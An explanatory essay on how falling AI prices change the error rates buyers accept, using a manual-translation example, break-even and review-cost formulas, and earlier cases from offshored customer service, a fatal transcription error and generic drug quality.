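# How falling prices affect the reliability buyers accept from automated work

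## What does it mean to trade reliability for a lower price?

Buyers can get most kinds of work at different levels of accuracy, and more accurate work usually costs more. A buyer who chooses a cheaper version, knowing that it will contain more mistakes, trades reliability for a lower price. People made this trade long before AI, but AI has made it common because it can now do much written work, from translation to computer code, for almost nothing.

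Suppose a firm that makes pressure cookers needs its 400-sentence manual translated into Polish. It can hire a professional translator, pay someone who knows both languages to correct a machine translation, or print the machine translation uncorrected. The firm is the *buyer*, meaning whoever chooses and pays for the work, but its customers will be the ones using the cooker if the manual is wrong.

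Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of the machine's 400 sentences contain an error that matters to someone using the cooker. A clumsy sentence that a cook still understands does not count. The machine's *error rate*, the share of items that contain such an error before any check, is 5%. If the person checking finds and fixes 16 of the 20, four bad sentences are printed. *Reliability*, the share of delivered work that is free of errors that matter for its use, is then 99%. Without the check it is 95%. A translator who made four such errors unaided would also deliver 99%, so reliability depends on the whole arrangement, not just the machine's error rate.

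Some errors cost far more than others. A wrong word for the colour of the lid might lead to one puzzled phone call, while a wrong pressure setting might scald somebody. The *loss per error* is the money value of the harm done by one uncaught error. Nobody at the firm reads Polish, so it has to pay someone who does before it can know even roughly how good the translation is. That expense is the *verification cost*. *Human review* is a check by a competent person who can reject or correct the work before anyone uses it, so a clerk looking over only the page layout doesn't count.

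A careful firm may also pay a second reader to check the safety warnings. In most manuals, the second reader finds nothing. This reader is part of the firm's *safety margin*, the reliability and spare checks beyond what is needed on an ordinary day, which stop an error before it does harm. A safety margin looks like waste nearly all the time, so it is easy to cut, and the firm may not notice the difference for years.

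The firm should print the machine's text if doing so saves more money than the extra errors are expected to cost.

### How a lower price can change reliability

When machine translation gets cheaper and becomes accurate enough to consider, a firm that has used a professional translator for years may switch to it and accept more errors. If it does, the translator loses the job and the firm's Polish customers get a worse manual than they got last year.

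A firm that already uses the machine may instead stop paying the reviewer who checks its output. The machine's error rate stays at 5% or falls slightly, but the reliability of the printed manual drops from 99% to about 95%. Anyone who tracks only the machine's accuracy will miss this drop.

Or the firm may order work that nobody did before. It never had the 3,000 customer comments on its Polish sales page translated because professionals charged too much, but machine translation is cheap enough that it now does. This lowers the average reliability of all the translations it buys, but no document has become worse, because the firm couldn't read the comments at all before. This is usually a gain, but it is a loss when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as when a cook trusts a mistranslated warning.

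A lower price can also raise reliability if the buyer spends the savings on better work or more checks. The firm could use the money it saved on the draft to pay its reviewer for two passes, or to hire a Polish-speaking engineer for the page on the pressure valve.

Average quality drops both when the firm dismisses its reviewer and when it starts translating comments, so a drop alone doesn't show whether low prices have made anything worse. To judge that, one has to know what the buyer did before.

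### How fast AI has become cheaper

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, mostly charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Models keep improving, so the price per token is a poor guide to what a buyer gets for the money. Researchers therefore track the price of a given level of performance. They choose a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date.

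In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. On one of them, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science called GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 got 33% of the questions right in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024 a much smaller model, Phi 4, got 53% right and cost $0.12 per million tokens. A trend line through the cheapest models of that period showed the price falling by a factor of 40 a year. For other benchmarks and scores, the factor ranged from 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

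Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a much lower figure, about 5 to 10 times a year. They calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. They then estimated how fast that cost fell among models with the same score, keeping only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, their central estimate was 4.7, but it was based on 13 data points and its interval was wide enough to include no fall at all.

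They give three reasons for the gap. Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. These models use many more tokens, so the bill can be high even when the price per token is low. Their own data also start in April 2024 and so miss the market's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Finally, they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI.

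Epoch AI's checks count against the first two of these explanations. When it recalculated six of its trends using the cost of the whole test, the largest difference was between 200 and 400 times a year. When it dropped the data from before January 2024, its median rose from 50 to 200 times a year, so prices in its data fell more slowly in the early years. The small number of models is a more convincing explanation. Epoch AI accepted trend lines based on as few as four prices. It got the 400-times figure, for instance, by extrapolating to a full year from four models whose price fell from $6.00 to $0.18 in under eight months. Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower estimate. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), it puts the trend at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year and concedes that the earlier work is not ideal evidence.

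The fullest update, published in September 2026, is Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026). It used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the report's most striking example. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, and by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. The price in that example fell by a factor of roughly 80 a year, much faster than the report's average.

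All these figures track the lowest price of reaching a fixed score. Market-wide price indexes fall more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) relates 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. It finds that the price of a token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, though they cover too few of the cheapest models to test Roodman's result. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses records from a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, and estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 70% a year.

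| Estimate | What it follows | Data from | Price divided each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest price per token at a fixed score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Bill for the whole test at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman | Cheapest cost of a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted prices on one marketplace | 2024 to 2026 | about 3.3 |
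| Zhu | Posted prices at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | about 1.7 |

Zhu, like Zhang and colleagues, reports that developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Instead, they release a new one that does more for a similar price. A buyer therefore gets most of the saving only by changing models, and what the buyer learned about the old model's mistakes may not hold for the new one.

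Meanwhile, the best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model of the day on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each improvement took larger models and longer reasoning. Buyers can therefore get last year's quality for a fraction of its earlier price, or pay more than last year's best cost to get this year's best. Which option they choose is an empirical question.

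Human checking has had no comparable fall in price. A reviewer paid $30 an hour costs 50 cents a minute. When an answer from o3 cost 30 cents, a one-minute check brought the total to 80 cents. When an answer costs $0.0004, the same check costs 1,250 times as much as the work it checks, which gives a buyer looking for further savings a reason to drop it. But the checked answer now costs about 50 cents instead of 80, so a buyer who paid for the check before can afford it more easily now.

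### Why a benchmark score is not reliability

A fixed benchmark score means a fixed error rate, which may be high. The exam performance that became about 725 times cheaper between o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna had one answer in four wrong. In Epoch AI's 2025 example, GPT-4-level performance meant getting two answers in three wrong on a four-option exam, where random guessing gets three in four wrong. These are real measurements of price, but they don't show the price of work that a firm could use unchecked.

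Benchmarks also count all wrong answers equally, whereas the cooker firm cares much more about a mistake about the valve than one about the lid. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that even the tasks in benchmarks built to resemble paid work are too self-contained to indicate full automation, though they expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with economic usefulness.

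A developer may have trained a model on a benchmark's questions, deliberately or not, which raises the model's score without making it better at anything else. Zhu tested for this and found suspicious patterns in six of the nine benchmarks to which the test could be applied. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the estimated price fall from about 59% a year to about 32%.

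The way models get cheaper may make this worse. Better chips explain only a modest part of the price decline. The computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Much of the rest comes from smaller models that achieve the same score, often through distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate the output of a large one. According to Epoch AI's February 2026 piece on inference costs, heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured price fall may be an artefact of the tests. Two models with the same score, one old and expensive and the other new and cheap, may therefore not be equally reliable on a buyer's own documents.

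Tests closer to real work give similar results. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that in 2025 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, still failed about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. Models scored between 60% and 90% in tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Models have improved since, but in a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong gave six recent ones real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. The six included the two models that rank highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

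### Why earlier cases of cheap work are useful

Buyers have had only a few years to adjust to cheap AI, and prices are still changing, so their present habits may not last. Their responses to three older changes have had time to settle. Offshoring moved office and service work to countries with lower wages. Crowdwork let firms pay strangers online small sums for short tasks such as labelling pictures. Machine translation offered a nearly free substitute for the work of skilled translators. In all three cases, buyers could get a much cheaper version of something they already bought, but they often doubted its accuracy and had to decide how much checking to pay for.

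Offshoring, crowdwork and machine translation are all imperfect models for AI. An offshore supplier has employees who can ask what an unclear instruction means, and it can lose the contract. Its price advantage came from wages and did not multiply every year. A buyer of crowdwork can put the same question to several strangers and compare their answers, which works as long as they do not all make the same mistake, but copies of one AI model very often do. Machine translation is the closest model, since its output is also fluent, instant and hard to judge for a buyer who cannot read it. But it does a single job, and professional translators were available to correct it. Firms now use AI for many jobs at once, including some for which they employ nobody able to review the result.

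In the older cases, the cheap option was often less accurate than the one it replaced, at least at first. But a cheap AI model released this year may well be more accurate than the expensive one a firm was using two years ago, so switching could save the firm money and reduce errors.

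## When does a lower price justify more errors?

Whether the cooker firm should accept more errors for a lower price depends on the total cost of each option, which includes the harm its errors do:

total cost = price + error rate × loss per error

The figures in this example are again invented. A translator charges $30 for a page of the manual, and one page in 100 contains an error that matters. AI translation costs $10 a page, and five pages in 100 contain such an error. If an error costs the firm $200 on average, the average total cost per page, including errors, is $32 for the translator and $20 for AI. If an error costs $1,000, the total is $40 for the translator and $60 for AI.

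Somewhere between those two figures is the *break-even loss*, the loss per error at which both options cost the buyer the same in total:

break-even loss = (human price − AI price) ÷ (AI error rate − human error rate)

Here AI saves $20 a page and adds 0.04 errors a page, so it breaks even when an error costs $500. The firm should use AI on pages where an error would cost less than that, and the translator on the rest.

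If the AI's price falls from $10 to $1, the break-even loss rises by $225, to $725. Further price cuts can add at most $25, because the break-even loss would be $750 even if the AI were free. AI prices may keep falling by a factor of 5 or 10 a year, but that will make little difference to this firm. The translator's fee and the gap between the two error rates matter far more. With free AI, the break-even loss would double to $1,500 if the translator charged $60, or would instead rise to $3,000 if the AI got only two pages in 100 wrong.

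A lower price for AI can reduce reliability, but only on some pages. Where an error costs between $500 and $725, the firm drops the translator because AI got cheaper, and its customers get five times as many errors on those pages. The firm had already dropped the translator for pages where an error costs less than $500, and it still pays one for pages where an error costs more than $725.

### Estimating the loss per error

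A firm can look up prices and test error rates, but it usually has to guess the loss per error. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, work out an example for medical diagnosis. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong and that a doctor faces a malpractice claim once in 100,000 diagnoses. Two thirds of claims follow a real error, so about one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a claim. At $500,000 a claim, a wrong diagnosis costs $333 on average. This estimate is very low for a medical error because it counts only malpractice payouts and leaves out most of the harm to patients.

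A rough estimate of how long an error takes to fix is often enough to decide whether to use a tool. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) does the same calculation in minutes of work and reports only the break-even point. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using as long as an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. A manager who thinks a fix takes between one and three hours doesn't need a more precise estimate, because even three hours is well below the break-even point.

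The formula assumes that human and AI errors are equally harmful. If the translator mostly gets lid colours wrong and the AI mostly gets pressure settings wrong, each needs its own loss figure. If each translator error costs $200, AI at $1 a page becomes the worse choice once each of its errors costs more than $620.

When buyers use the same calculation to choose between two AI models, low prices favour the more accurate one. Zellinger and Thomson gave six models 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Three were reasoning models, which cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others but made far fewer mistakes. The reasoning models were the better buy once a wrong answer cost the buyer more than 20 cents. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as one cent.) When waiting also cost the buyer up to $5 a minute, the threshold rose to about $10. Zellinger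 and Thomson conclude that buyers automating meaningful work should usually take the most capable model, because the AI bill is small compared with the harm from errors. They tested only mathematics, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training, but the argument applies wherever an answer costs far less than a mistake.

### When is a reviewer worth paying for?

The firm can also pay a reviewer $8 to check each AI page. Suppose the *detection rate*, the share of errors that a check catches, is 80%, and the reviewer fixes whatever she finds at no extra cost. She catches four of the five bad pages in every 100, which leaves the same 1% error rate as the translator's. With AI at $1 a page, a reviewed page costs $9 instead of the translator's $30, so it is the better choice however much the firm loses per error.

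The firm still has to decide whether to pay the reviewer at all. She prevents 0.04 errors a page for $8, so she is worth hiring when an error costs more than $200. In general, review pays when

loss per error > review cost ÷ (AI error rate × detection rate)

If a less careful reviewer catches only 40% of errors, three pages in 100 still go out wrong. Review is then worth paying for only above $400, and above $1,050 the firm does best to go back to the translator.

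| Loss per error | Translator | AI alone | AI, reviewer catches 80% | AI, reviewer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $31 | $6 | $10 | $12 |
| $500 | $35 | $26 | $14 | $24 |
| $1,000 | $40 | $51 | $19 | $39 |
| $2,000 | $50 | $101 | $29 | $69 |

*Total cost per page, with AI at $1 and review at $8.*

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. Review is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of an error by more than the cost of the review divided by the loss the error would cause. Some mistakes cost more than others, so a firm shouldn't use the same confidence cut-off for every field on a form. The paper also notes that reviewers differ in skill and sometimes introduce errors of their own, which the example above leaves out.

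Review can also cost so much that using AI saves no money. If checking a page took nearly as long as translating it and cost $29, the reviewed page would cost $30 and the firm would save nothing. *The Checking Problem* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI in regulated firms. AI saves money on copying fields out of a document, even if a person reviews everything, because the results are easy to check, but not on work that is mostly judgement, where checking costs nearly as much as deciding.

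Reviewing AI output can cancel much of the savings, as figures from OpenAI show. Its *GDPval* (2025) compares AI models with experienced professionals on tasks taken from real jobs. According to Lijo, OpenAI announced that the best models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than the experts. But when an expert reviewed every output and redid the failures, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, however fast the model became.

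### Why would a buyer stop checking?

The AI's price does not affect whether review is worth its cost. Review makes up more of the bill as AI gets cheaper, but cutting the reviewer saves $8 a page and lets through four more bad pages in every 100, whether the AI's page costs $10 or $1. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds the same point into its model of when firms automate. In the model, a firm compares a worker's wage with the cost of computing plus the wages for review and correction, which remain even if computing is free.

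A lower price alone therefore gives a buyer no reason to stop reviewing a given task. If buyers stop reviewing it as prices fall, something else must have changed.

The AI may have become more accurate. If it gets only one page in 100 wrong, the careful reviewer is worth her $8 a page only when an error costs more than $1,000. If errors cost less than that, a firm can drop her and keep the 99% reliability it had before. A lower price can also make a more accurate model worth using. Suppose the price of this one fell from $20 a page to $2. A firm that was paying $9 for a reviewed page can switch to it, drop the reviewer and save $7 a page without printing any more errors. A firm that was printing the cheap model's pages unchecked can get more accurate ones for an extra dollar a page.

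In Lijo's model of checking, workers choose how long to check. In his example, a checker takes five minutes on average to find an existing error, fixing it takes ten minutes, and an error that gets out causes a loss of 600 minutes. The worker should then check whenever the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time, and stop when the remaining risk falls to that level. The finished work therefore has the same 0.85% error rate whether the AI starts out wrong 20% of the time or 2%. A better model saves time, but it doesn't make the finished work more reliable until its own error rate falls below about 0.85%. This result depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with checking time, and nobody has yet tested the prediction on people.

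A buyer who stops checking also needs to know that the AI is that accurate. Lijo calculates that a buyer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. Few buyers are likely to do this for every kind of document each time they change models.

Buyers who skip that work may be wrong about the error rate. Lijo ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafts had a tenth as many errors as they actually did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when he gave it the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Human reviewers have other reasons for missing errors, but anyone who uses a wrong error rate to decide how much to check will check the wrong amount.

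Reviewers may also have too much to do. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose tasks wait in line for human attention. Checking one draft delays all the work behind it, so each check causes more delay as the line grows. It then makes sense to check only the riskier drafts, and to spend less time on those. In the translation example, if an $8 review also caused $12 of delay elsewhere, it would be worth doing only when an error cost more than $500, up from $200. Cheap AI can cause this overload, because a firm that pays almost nothing for drafts will order more of them. The result is theoretical, and a firm can avoid the delays by hiring more reviewers, which is worth doing wherever an error costs more than $200.

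Finally, the buyer may not bear the full loss from errors. If a wrong pressure setting scalds a customer, and the customer bears most of the loss, the firm's own loss per error may be under $200 even when the full loss is far higher.

### Why firms may automate only part of a task

So far we have assumed that the AI's error rate is fixed, but a firm can often pay to lower it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much accuracy is worth buying. Accuracy gets steeply more expensive as a system approaches perfection, so a firm may do best to buy a fairly good system and keep people for what it can't handle. In radiology, for example, the AI might narrow the possible findings on a scan to a few plausible ones and leave the radiologist to choose between them.

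To measure how fast the cost rises, they ran scaling-law experiments, which test how a model's performance improves with more data, more training and a larger model. They adapted an image-recognition model to new tasks in 80 set-ups, varying the number of categories to tell apart, the number of training images and the size of the model. They estimate from a fitted curve that, on a task with two categories, a small system would save 80% of the human work, and a system with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the model size would save 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase would raise the saving from 35% to 75%.

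To determine how accurate a system has to be, Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the jobs in 2023. They asked how often workers normally make mistakes and took that as the standard the AI had to meet. The final analysis covered 420 of the surveyed tasks, such as inspecting baggage or identifying animals. GPT-4o estimated how complex each task was, and researchers checked its estimates. The team then used US data on wages and firm sizes to calculate the cheapest mix of AI and human labour for each task.

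Firms that build their own systems would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of the visual work AI could technically do, measured by pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. The main obstacle is a fixed engineering cost of about $3.5 million per system over five years, which most firms can't recover from one task.

If all firms in a narrowly defined industry use the same system, the share worth automating jumps to 96.7%. If the whole economy does, it reaches 99.6%, nearly all of it full automation. By Li and colleagues' own figures, partial automation is cheapest mainly for firms that build their own systems, though they describe it more broadly as often the cheapest outcome even in the long run. Thousands of firms already rent the same few language models. In the economic model, firms choose more accurate systems when the fixed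 cost is spread over more users, so cheaper AI need not mean worse work.

The study can't show whether buyers accept more errors, because it requires every option to match the usual human error rate. It also assumes that workers make up for any accuracy the AI lacks, so it doesn't account for reviewers who miss 60% of the errors. The required accuracy comes from an average of about ten survey answers per task, and the engineering cost comes from a single IBM project. The study covers only visual tasks, and those worth automating account for less than 4% of US pay, even if the whole economy shares each system.

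### Machines that are barely worth using

A buyer will switch to AI even if the total saving is tiny. Suppose an error on a page costs $1,000 and the reviewer catches 40% of the AI's errors. With AI at $10 a page, the reviewed page costs $48 in total, including expected losses from errors, and the translator's costs $40, so the translator keeps the work. With AI at $1, the reviewed page costs $39, and the buyer switches to save $1 a page. The translator loses a $30 job, the reviewer gets $8 of work, and three pages in 100 go out with errors instead of one.

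The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just cheap enough to adopt but little better than the people they replace. In their 2019 paper *Automation and New Tasks*, they argue that automation always reduces labour's share of the value a business produces. It may still raise the demand for workers if it makes production much cheaper, because firms then expand and need people for other tasks. A so-so technology displaces workers but saves too little money to create much of this extra demand.

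According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu's own example is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant. The machines caused delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted the decision was a mistake. Tesla misjudged what the machines could do, but the translation firm gains almost nothing even though its calculations are correct.

Even if the AI were free, the firm would save only $2 a page instead of $1. With a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors, the firm would save $21 a page at the present AI price.

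## What happened to quality when companies moved work offshore?

The cooker firm can calculate its best choice because it knows every error rate. A company considering offshoring could look up wages abroad, but it usually had to guess how many more mistakes it would get. In customer service, satisfaction fell slightly after work moved offshore, and it may have fallen about as much when companies outsourced the work within their own country. Where mistakes could injure people, one case ended in a fatal overdose, while other work had error rates below 1%. The checks on the work seem to have mattered more than how far away it was done.

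Offshoring often goes with *outsourcing*, which means paying another company to do the work, but they are separate decisions. A US bank that opens its own call centre in Manila has offshored the work without outsourcing it, while hiring a call-centre company in Ohio would only be outsourcing.

### Customer service

Whitaker, Krishnan and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Customer Service Offshoring Impact Customer Satisfaction?*, followed 150 North American firms and business units from 1998 to 2006. They measured satisfaction with the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which surveys about 250 customers of each firm every year and scores the firm from 0 to 100. No law makes firms report their offshoring, so the lead author went through 60,000 to 70,000 news articles to find out which firms had moved what work offshore. The team then estimated how a firm's score differed under each arrangement,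 allowing for firm size, industry and the general rise in scores over the period.

| Arrangement | Firms using it | All firms | Service firms | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, outside supplier abroad | 32 | −1.25* | −0.60 | −1.66* |
| Customer service, outside supplier in North America | 51 | −0.62 | −0.99 | −0.55 |
| Customer service, firm's own centre abroad | 4 | +0.09 | +4.02 | −0.59 |
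| Back office, outside supplier abroad | 89 | −0.29 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Back office, firm's own centre abroad | 24 | +0.08 | +1.53* | −0.75 |

*Estimated difference in satisfaction, in points out of 100. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level. Back office means work such as IT and accounting, which customers don't see.*

Firms that hired a supplier abroad to deal with customers scored 1.25 points lower. Those that hired one in North America scored 0.62 points lower, though the evidence for that drop is weaker. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the two drops differ. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that customers may be reacting to outsourcing more than to distance, perhaps because an outside agent knows less about the product. Firms that ran their own centres abroad had no such drop, which fits this explanation, but there were only four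 of them. Among manufacturers, running such centres was associated with a fall of 1.48 points in a related score for perceived quality, which is evidence against the explanation.

The drop for service firms that hired a supplier abroad was small enough to be due to chance. Whitaker and colleagues think bank customers will accept service from anywhere as long as they get it, whereas people who call an electronics company usually have a broken product and little patience. That explanation is plausible, but the difference between service firms and manufacturers is also within the margin of error. Whitaker and colleagues also report an improvement in back-office work. Firms that sent it to suppliers abroad scored 0.92 points lower in 1998–2002 and 0.39 points lower in 2003–2006. The later drop is not statistically significant, but neither is the difference between the two periods.

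The firms were not randomly assigned to these arrangements. A company in financial trouble may close its call centre and cut its product budget in the same year, and its score would fall even if the new call centre were as good as the old one. News reports are also an imperfect record of which firms moved work offshore. When India's software trade association checked which of the firms were offshoring to India in 2005, its answers matched the news reports for 80% of them.

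The index covers all buyers, whether or not they called for help, so satisfaction among callers may have dropped by much more than 1.25 points. The index is also a poor measure of reliability, because callers may judge a call by the agent's foreign accent or by how pleasant the conversation was, rather than by whether the answer was right.

### Why did firms do it anyway?

Firms could save 25% to 30% of their costs by outsourcing and offshoring customer service, according to research that Whitaker and colleagues cite. In one survey, 81% of customers disapproved of the practice, but only 16% were boycotting a firm over it.

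Whitaker and colleagues suggest that firms took the risk partly because hiring a supplier abroad did no more damage than hiring one at home, so a firm that had decided to outsource might as well take the lower price. They also suggest that firms expected attitudes to soften, and that they may have cared less about the customers who objected most, who tended to be older, poorer and less educated. The prospect of losing frequent-flier miles or credit card rewards can also discourage customers from leaving.

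This explains why 81% could disapprove while far fewer left, but the study has no data on costs or profits, so it can't show that offshoring was profitable. The University of Michigan's *Offshoring*, a press release about the same data, reports that an average fall in the satisfaction index goes with a 1% to 5% fall in a firm's stock-market value. A hypothetical company worth $1 billion that spends $10 million a year on customer service would save up to $3 million a year and lose $10 million to $50 million of its value. If investors value a lasting saving at ten times its yearly amount, the saving is worth up to $30 million, so the move could produce a net gain or a net loss.

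The release advises firms to spend some of the savings on extra services for customers. A firm that did so might offer better service than before, but the data don't show how many did.

Some firms brought the work back. In November 2003 the computer maker Dell stopped sending corporate customers' technical-support calls to Bangalore after those customers complained about the service, but it kept sending home users' calls there. A bad answer could cost Dell far more if it drove away a company that bought thousands of computers than if it drove away someone with one laptop.

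### How 8 units of insulin became 80

A wrong dose can kill a patient before anyone corrects it, so errors in medical work can be more serious than a bad answer to a customer, who can call again. In March 2008 Thomas Hospital in Fairhope, Alabama, discharged Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old diabetic, after treating her for a clogged dialysis port. She then needed care at a rehabilitation centre, which relied on the hospital for her list of medicines.

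Juno's doctor dictated a summary that included her medicines. The hospital paid an American company, Precyse Solutions, to transcribe such recordings, and Precyse passed the work to subcontractors in India. According to trial testimony reported in Birmingham Medical News' *Legal Perils of Problematic Transcription* (2013), American transcriptionists earned about $19.50 an hour and Indian ones earned at most $350 a month. The hospital saved about two cents per line of text.

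The doctor had prescribed 8 units of Levemir, a type of insulin, but the typed summary listed 80 and contained two other critical errors. Senior staff in Mumbai were supposed to review the text before it went back to the hospital through Atlanta. The family's lawyer told Business Alabama, in *Top Dollar Jury Awards*, that nobody followed that procedure.

According to Rubin, Russell and Cohn's *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, a nurse at the hospital needed the dose before the doctor had checked or signed the summary. The original forms were unavailable because the records department was scanning them, so the nurse copied the dose from the unsigned summary onto an admission order the doctor had already signed. Staff at the rehabilitation centre received what looked like a valid order and gave Juno ten times her dose. Her heart stopped. They resuscitated her, but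 she never regained consciousness and died on 27 March.

The supplier's reviewers, the doctor, the nurse and the staff at the rehabilitation centre could all have caught the typist's mistake. Four independent checks that each caught 80% of errors would together miss only one error in 625, but these checks weren't independent. Because the order was already signed, the doctor seemed to have approved the dose, so the rehabilitation centre had less reason to question it. A typist working inside the hospital could have made the same mistake, and the pre-signed form would have made it just as hard to notice.

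The low price still played a part. Officials of the Indian firms testified that their firms had not worked to American accuracy standards, although Precyse's officials had claimed that they did. The hospital's staff didn't know that the typing was being done abroad. The family's lawyer says that American transcriptionists, whose new job was to train the Indian typists and review their work, complained about its quality, and that one with more than 25 years' experience was fired after complaining. So the hospital may never have compared the saving with a known increase in errors. A saving of two cents a line would have justified very few errors, because it would take 500 million lines to cover the cost of one death, using $10 million as a round figure.

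In December 2012 a jury found the hospital, Precyse and two Indian subcontractors negligent and awarded the family $140 million, twice what their lawyer had suggested. AP reported that the hospital called the verdict excessive and planned to appeal. The hospital, Precyse and one subcontractor, Medusind Solutions, eventually settled confidentially. The other subcontractor, Sam Tech Datasys, did not contest the verdict. The amount the family received is not public.

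One lawsuit can't show how often offshore typists made such mistakes, or whether American ones made fewer.

### Generic drugs made in India and the United States

Researchers have compared many more cases in the making of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired and fill about 90% of US prescriptions. Making pills is different from typing, but patients and pharmacists have even less chance of spotting a mistake.

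In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025), In Joon Noh and four colleagues asked whether drugs made in India harm American patients more often than the same drugs made in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for the US market, does not disclose which factory makes which drug. The team worked this out from a database of drug labels, according to a release from the Kelley School of Business, where one of them teaches. They then matched drugs that had the same active ingredient and form, such as a tablet, and entered the body by the same route.

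The study compared 1,284 drugs made in emerging economies with 1,159 made in advanced ones, according to the news report *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. India made 93% of the first group, and the United States made most of the second. Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk* (2025) reports that the drugs were on sale in the US between 2009 and 2018. For each drug, the researchers used an FDA database to count reports of serious harm to patients, including hospitalisation, disability and death.

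After adjustment for sales volume and other factors, the Indian drugs had 54% more of these reports than the matched American drugs. Drugs that had been on the market for years accounted for the whole difference. The price of a generic keeps falling as more companies make it, and the researchers suspect that manufacturers of older drugs cut costs in ways that damage quality.

Drug manufacturers dispute this. The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large companies, told the Deccan Herald that the reports don't prove that a drug caused the harm, suffer from reporting bias and don't show how many patients took each drug. The American generics industry's trade association makes a similar case against using the database to compare products, without naming the study (AAM, 2026). It points out that the database contains duplicates, that companies must report harm whatever its cause,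 and that publicity can increase the number of reports. The FDA itself warns against using the reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs.

The study's design reduces some of these problems. The researchers accounted for the volume sold, which partly makes up for the missing patient count, and two versions of the same tablet should go to patients with similar illnesses. Ball (2025), one of the researchers, argues in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* that random flaws in the data could not produce such a strong result. But the flaws may not be random, because a company that records complaints carefully will send the FDA more reports than a careless one and will look more dangerous. Having 54% more reports also does not mean having 54% more defective pills, because properly made drugs have side effects too.

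The alliance also cites factory inspections. The share of Indian plants that received the FDA's worst rating fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024, when the worldwide figure was 14%. But the FDA has usually given Indian plants weeks or months of notice and American plants little or none. Ball describes a working paper on an FDA trial of unannounced inspections in India. The odds of the worst rating were nearly 250% higher than when the same plants knew inspectors were coming. The good ratings may therefore partly reflect the time plants had to prepare.

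The FDA has since added checks. In May 2025 it announced more surprise inspections abroad, and in November 2026 it said it would test more of the drugs themselves (Roy, 2026: *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*).

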